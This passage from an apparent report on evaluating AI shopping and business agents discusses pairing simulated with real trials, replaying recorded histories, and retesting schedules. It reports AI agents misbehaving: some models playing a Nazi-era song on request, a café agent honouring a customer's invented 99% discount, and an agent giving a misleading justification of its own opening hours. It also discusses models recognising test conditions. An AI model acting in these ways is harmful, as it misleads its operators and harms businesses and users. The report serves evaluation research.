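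Much of that disagreement may be noise from using single runs, which is easy to reduce on the simulated side. Take the earlier example in which failure probabilities average 30% with a standard deviation of 20 points, and assume perfect transfer. The variance of a real outcome is 0.21. The difference between one real and one simulated run has a variance of 0.34, so pairing single runs at full weight makes the estimate less precise. If researchers average many runs of each simulated scenario, the variance of the difference drops to 0.17. With enough simulated scenarios, the test would then need about a fifth fewer real purchases for the same precision.

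Robot tests have produced savings of about this size. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) had robot arms pick up and place everyday objects, with 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulated ones. They averaged many simulated attempts for each real trial. The method saved over 25% of the real trials when simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.72, and over 20% when the correlation was 0.59. In a third test, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation saved no real trials.

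The paired scenarios must be a random sample of all the scenarios. If the live trial includes only $10 purchases because of the card's limit, it can't correct the simulated failure rate for $1,000 ones. The simple margin formula is unreliable when failures are rare. If all 50 pairs agree, it leaves no margin for simulation error, although the true disagreement rate could still be nearly 6%. Badithela and colleagues avoided this problem by using intervals that remain valid in small samples.

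### Building simulations from real records

Researchers can also build simulations from real events, so they don't have to guess what customers ask for and the agent sees a real history.

Each real business is a sample of one, a problem Petersson (2026) called "N=1" in *Vending-Bench*, a talk about Andon Labs' experiments. For example, an AI radio host running on Gemini once played a listener's request for "Erika", a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and later apologised. The incident shows that this failure can happen, but Andon Labs can't run hundreds of identical radio stations to find out how often it does.

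The company copies the agent's accumulated history up to a chosen moment, clones its environment and continues the run in simulation. It replayed the song request 25 times per model. Grok 4.3 played the song in more than 90% of replays and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did, though with only 25 runs each, their true rates could be as high as 11%. In some replays, Gemini's reasoning mentioned the song's history and the need for care, but it played the song anyway, so scoring only the reasoning would have missed the failure.

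According to Petersson, agents show far fewer signs of suspecting a simulation in these replays, particularly in the first few turns. Later turns come from a simulator, so this advantage probably fades. Andon Labs chose the song request because it had gone wrong, so the replays estimate how often each model fails at that moment, but not how often such moments arise.

OpenAI's approach can estimate overall rates because Williams and colleagues sampled ordinary ChatGPT conversations at random. Among types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, their simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Difficult prompts predicted it correctly in seven, about what chance would give. A model asked whether each conversation was real or a test labelled 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% of real ones it labelled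 that way. It labelled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests.

Their largest errors came mainly from the simulated surroundings, including tools, and less from changes in what users asked. If the surroundings had been simulated perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. This is a problem for shopping agents because checkouts, stock and card checks keep changing. A separate experiment with coding agents made some progress by having another model imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge comparing real and simulated continuations initially mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. After the imitator got access to the original conversation, the code files, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

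A payments company could do something similar with recorded shopping sessions by stopping each one at the checkout page, letting a new model choose the next action, and counting how often the model clicks "Pay" on an order that breaks the user's limit. The replay needs no reply from anyone because it measures only that one action.

Haggling is much harder to replay. At the Stockholm café, a customer emailed to say they had been given a 99% discount and asked how to use it. The agent, then running on Gemini, told them to mention it to the barista. A more careful model might refuse, but the record doesn't show how the customer would have replied to a refusal. They might have given up, invented a manager's approval or tried again the next day. A simulated customer has to supply that reply, which brings back the errors found in τ-bench.

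The café's agent made the same kind of mistake with its own records. When Andon Labs asked the agent, by then running on GPT-5.5, to justify the opening hours, it replied that they were ideal because there had been no sales outside them, even though the café had never been open at any other time.

Past records also contain too few rare disasters and too few new situations, such as large purchases that people don't yet trust agents to make. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more dangerous cases and correcting the rates afterwards, but that works only for dangers that somebody can already recognise.

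Outside researchers are also limited because companies rarely share their logs. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the typical error grew from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Public data like this is still useful for chatbots, but a shopping equivalent would need complete sessions, including failed payments and later refunds, from users who agreed to publication.

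### How long a result lasts

A transfer result describes one combination of model, tools, safeguards and shops on certain dates. Zhan and colleagues argue that transfer must be tested again if any of these conditions changes. Their own tests support this. At two other sites with different equipment, the software never reported the wrong state in their trials, because the devices there had to confirm each change first. Similarly, a shop that confirms an order only after the payment clears could prevent a failure that is common at other shops.

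The four ChatGPT models that Williams and colleagues studied were deployed between August 2025 and March 2026, so a live trial lasting several months could easily finish after its model had been replaced. The new model may have a different failure rate, and the size of the simulation's error may change too. In the comparison of copied and live websites, the gap varied from 4 to 19 points between agents.

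A test result can also become outdated while the model stays the same. In Williams and colleagues' data, misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Updates to the system's instructions may explain part of the variation. A merchant's new bot detection or redesigned checkout could also suddenly change a shopping agent's failure rate.

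Every published rate should carry the test dates, the exact model and tool versions, and a list of changes that would trigger a new test. Between full tests, researchers could repeat a small set of live purchases to check whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose an agent normally fails in 10% of purchases, and researchers make 20 purchases each month and run a full retest if five or more fail. If the true rate jumped to 30%, the chance of triggering a retest in the first month would be about 76%. If it rose only to 15%, the chance would be about 17%. Even if the rate stayed at 10%, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.
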